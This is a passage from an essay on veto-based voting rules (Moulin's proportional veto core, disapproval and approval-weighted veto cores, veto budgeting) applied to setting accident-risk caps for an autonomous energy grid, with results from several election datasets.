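*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) traces the idea to Dennis Mueller's 1978 "voting by veto". Each voter proposes one option, and the status quo joins the list. Each voter in turn then strikes out the remaining option they like least. The list has one more option than there are voters, so exactly one survives, and nobody is left with their least favourite. Any voter can strike out the status quo, whereas under a unanimity rule it wins whenever somebody refuses to agree. But the result can depend on who strikes first.

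### Moulin's proportional veto core

Moulin (1981), in *The proportional veto principle*, gave the power to groups, which removes the dependence on turns. With n voters and m options, a group of k voters has the veto power

v = ⌈mk/n⌉ − 1

A group can veto v options, where v is the largest whole number strictly below the group's proportional share of the list. A group blocks an option c if its members all prefer every option in some set B to c, and at most v options lie outside B. The group could then veto everything outside B, including c. The proportional veto core contains every option that no group blocks.

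On the grid, suppose 100 people vote on five caps: 1 in 100, 1 in 320, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 3,200 and 1 in 10,000. The residents always prefer a tighter cap, while the operator's side, made up of its staff, owners and some industrial customers, always prefers a looser one.

| Residents : operator's side | Residents block | Operator's side blocks | Caps that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | the 2 loosest | the 2 strictest | 1 in 1,000 |
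| 60 : 40 | the 2 loosest | the strictest | 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,200 |
| 70 : 30 | the 3 loosest | the strictest | 1 in 3,200 |
| 85 : 15 | the 4 loosest | none | 1 in 10,000 |

In the second row, the residents' proportional share is exactly three caps and the other side's is exactly two. If both sides could veto their full shares, no cap would remain, so the formula stops just short of a full share.

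Moulin proved that there is always an option no group can block. Suppose the voters take turns, each striking out their least favourite remaining options, up to slightly less than a hundredth of the list and in fractions of an option if necessary. The strikes add up to less than the whole list, so part of some option c remains. If a group could block c because its members all prefer the options in B, none of them would have struck anything in B while c was available, so all their strikes would have fallen outside B. But a group that can block c has enough strikes to remove everything outside B, including c, so no part of c could have remained.

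### Asking what people would accept

A ranking doesn't show whether a voter's last choice is a disaster or a mild disappointment. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, describe three voters choosing among options a, b, c and d. The first voter accepts b and c, the second b and d, and the third c and d. Each ranks a third and their other unacceptable option last. With one veto each, they strike out d, c and b, leaving only a, which none of them accepts.

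In the collective-consent paper from the ASPAI project, each voter gives a payoff for every option and a threshold below which options are unacceptable. Dong and colleagues use these ballots to find the options society consents to, which may be all of them or none. Their examples include autonomous energy grids, whose operators must decide what the system may do without human approval.

They give three reasons for excluding an option, and a rule for each:

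- **Too few people accept it.** The rule is a threshold, such as half the voters. Dong and colleagues prove that only threshold rules judge each option independently of the others while meeting some basic conditions of equal treatment.
- **It comes at the disproportionate expense of a cohesive minority.** The rule is the disapproval veto core, an adaptation of Moulin's.
- **A clearly better option exists.** The rule compares options in pairs and keeps those that beat or tie every other option, directly or through a chain of comparisons. If everyone accepts some option, only options that everyone accepts remain.

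Under the disapproval veto core, a group of k voters blocks an option c if

1. the share of the list that every member prefers to c is greater than 1 − k/n, and
2. no member finds c acceptable.

The first condition is Moulin's in another form. The second stops people from helping to block something they could live with.

Suppose the 60 residents among the grid's 100 voters accept 1 in 1,000 or anything stricter, and the 40 voters on the operator's side accept 1 in 1,000 or anything looser.

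| Cap | Voters who accept it | Majority threshold | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40 | out | out | out |
| 1 in 320 | 40 | out | out | out |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | stays | stays | stays |
| 1 in 3,200 | 60 | stays | stays | out |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60 | stays | out | out |

A majority threshold lets the residents impose the strictest cap on the other side, but the disapproval veto core prevents this. If the residents could also tolerate 1 in 320, they could no longer block it, and three caps would survive.

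The second condition doesn't fix the problem in the example from Halpern and colleagues, because the disapproval veto core still leaves only the option that nobody accepts. The last column of the table shows the remedy that Dong and colleagues reach through a game.

### A budget for vetoes

In the veto budgeting game, excluding the whole list takes a total veto budget of 1, so excluding any one of the five caps takes 1/5. Each of the 100 voters has a budget of slightly less than 1/100, which they can use on one option or split among several. Removing one cap therefore takes at least 21 voters, and the 60 residents together can remove two caps but not three.

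Voters judge a set of surviving options by the worst one in it. Dong and colleagues prove that the disapproval veto core excludes an option exactly when every pattern of spending that spares it is unstable. Under any such pattern, some group that finds the option unacceptable could rearrange its own spending to make every member better off, whatever the other voters did. An option's exclusion can therefore be explained by pointing to the people who would have spent to remove it.

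Larger budgets mean more vetoes. Doubling them guarantees that every surviving option has the support of at least half the voters, but it also doubles the power of every small group. The approval-weighted veto core instead lets k voters who reject an option block it if

k/a > 1 − (the share of the list that they all prefer to it)

where a is the number of voters who accept the option. Options that nobody accepts drop out automatically. On the grid, 60 voters accept 1 in 3,200 and 40 reject it, and the 40 prefer three of the five caps. Since 40/60 is more than 1 − 3/5, they can block it.

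The table gives the share of the list that a group can be sure of excluding, even if everyone else accepts everything.

| Size of group, out of 100 | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted | Doubled budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 25 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 40 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 50 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Approval weighting also prevents new objectors from saving an option, which can happen under fixed budgets. Suppose 61 of 100 voters reject a cap of 1 in 1,000 as too loose, which is just enough to block it. If two newcomers reject the same cap as too strict, the 61 fall below three fifths of the voters and can no longer block it, so the new objections save the cap. Dong and colleagues looked for such reversals under doubled budgets and found them in 56 of 60 elections about kidney patients.

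### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues ran seven rules on five collections of elections:

- **CoVal:** 319 ethical prompts, for each of which people ranked four AI-generated responses and could flag any as unacceptable.
- **Synthetic:** 600 computer-generated elections with 50 voters and five options.
- **Political:** nine surveys taken around real elections.
- **Kidney:** 60 elections over 100 invented transplant patients, based on 301 people's views about what should give a patient priority.
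- **Moral Machine:** 60 elections over 100 random policies for driverless cars, in which the voters are 137 countries whose values come from an online experiment.

The table counts how often two of the simpler rules went wrong.

| Dataset | Elections | Veto core kept an option that under half accept | Majority threshold kept an option that a group could veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 52 | 50 |
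| Synthetic | 600 | 347 | 115 |
| Political | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 60 | 0 |

In the median political survey, only 4% of voters accepted the least popular option that the disapproval veto core kept, compared with 59% for the approval-weighted version. That version made neither mistake in any election, as the theorems guarantee, so the useful finding is how often the simpler rules fail.

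The approval-weighted version keeps options that are clearly worse than others. For 175 of the CoVal prompts, at least one response was accepted by everyone, and for 132 of these the rule also kept a response that somebody had rejected. Adding the pairwise comparison as a final step removed all such cases.

This evidence comes from settings fairly different from a safety negotiation, and none of the voters considered a cap on the risk of an accident. In the kidney and Moral Machine elections, the researchers calculated the payoffs and decided which options counted as acceptable, for example by having each country accept its top 20%, 30% or 40% of policies. The counts of unpopular options also exclude elections in which a rule left no options.

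### Power by headcount

Under these rules, a group's bargaining power comes from its size. The operator's threat to run its unverified controller doesn't change how anyone ranks the five caps, so it doesn't change which caps survive the vetoes. The neglected town got a looser cap than its neighbour because its old control room was worse. Under these rules, both towns would get the same caps if their people voted in the same proportions.

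Veto rights also remove the advantage of extreme preferences. In Cederborg's case, the random-dictator fallback led nine parties to accept a lesser harm from a hostile tenth. If the list contains only the nine's favourite outcome, the lesser harm and the worst harm, the nine can block two options and the tenth can block none, so the nine get their favourite. The result is the same whether they value the worst harm at −100 or −1,000.

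But somebody has to decide who gets a vote, as with the tickets in a random-dictator lottery. If the operator has one vote and 500 households have one each, the operator can't block anything and only the strictest cap survives. Likewise, if 5% of voters depend on electrical medical equipment, they can't block anything unless the list has more than 20 options.

### Who writes the list

The value of a veto over a fifth of the options depends on what the options are. With 60 residents and 40 voters on the operator's side, vetoes on the original five caps leave 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,200. Suppose the operator drafts the list and adds five caps between 1 in 100 and 1 in 320. The residents can block the five loosest caps and the operator's side can block the three strictest. The remaining caps are about 1 in 250 and 1 in 320, although no voter has changed their mind.

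Adding extra options to the list can be dangerous when one party is hostile. Suppose Cederborg's ten parties vote on the outcome that nine of them favour and 19 different harms. The hostile tenth party can block one option, and it blocks the only good one. The other nine can block 17 of the harms, which leaves the two mildest.

Weights can prevent padding. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) lets each voter and each option have any weight. Under the rule in *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026), a group can block an option if the group's weight exceeds 1 minus the total weight of the options it prefers to that one. If near-copies of a cap split a single weight, adding more copies has little effect.

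Someone still has to set the weights, and their choice affects the result, as it did in Echenique and Núñez's game. The residents' 60% share produces a cap of about 1 in 1,600 if equal steps in x are weighted equally, and about 1 in 250 if equal steps in blackout probability are weighted equally.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, face this problem with written statements, of which there are infinitely many. They weight each statement by how likely a chosen source, such as a language model, is to produce it. If the model insults a minority 1% of the time, that minority can block the insults even if it is small. The weights can also decide the outcome. In one of their proofs, voters split evenly between two options, and the option with slightly more weight wins. They accept that voters must find the source broadly acceptable, which is itself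 something to negotiate.

AI companies often write the first draft of safety specifications. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that the main developers' frameworks all track cyber, biological and automated AI research risks. A public vote limited to thresholds from those frameworks could tighten a limit on cyberattacks but couldn't add one on blackouts.

### When nothing survives, or too much does

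The disapproval veto core always leaves at least one option on a finite list, but the approval-weighted version can exclude every option, as it does in the example from Halpern and colleagues. On the grid, suppose the 40 voters on the operator's side declare the cap of 1 in 1,000 unacceptable. They prefer two of the five caps to it, and 40/60 is more than 1 − 2/5, so they can block it, which leaves no cap.

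Someone must then specify what happens, and that outcome is a fallback point. If the operator may run its uncapped controller, which is worth 0.8 to it, the operator's side does better by rejecting the 1 in 1,000 cap, which is worth 0.75. If the old control room stays instead, which is worth 0.2, the operator's side should accept the cap. Dong and colleagues assume that voters answer truthfully and leave incentives to later work.

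Even under Moulin's rule, every option on an infinite list can also be blocked if there is always another that everyone prefers. Chooi and colleagues avoid this by requiring a blocking group to exceed its usual threshold by a small margin. Their procedure draws random options and asks randomly chosen voters to strike out the one they like least until one remains. For a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, their formula requires nearly 11,000 options, which few human voters would read.

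More often, vetoes leave too many options. Ianovski and Kondratev show that when many voters rank a few options at random, Moulin's core contains half of them on average. Dong and colleagues leave the final choice to a later stage. On the grid, under the disapproval veto core, that stage would choose between 1 in 1,000, which gives the operator a payoff of 0.75, and 1 in 3,200, which gives it 0.44. Choosing by majority vote would give the residents the stricter cap, and choosing by bargaining would again require a fallback.

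Ianovski and Kondratev propose a method that treats all voters alike. Voters "eat" options from the bottom of their rankings at equal speed, and the last option left wins. With 60 residents and 40 on the other side, both caps disappear at the same moment, so the tie remains.

Veto rights also can't bind a party that is free to leave, so an operator with an uncapped controller would refuse even the looser of the two caps unless a regulator can enforce the result of the vote.
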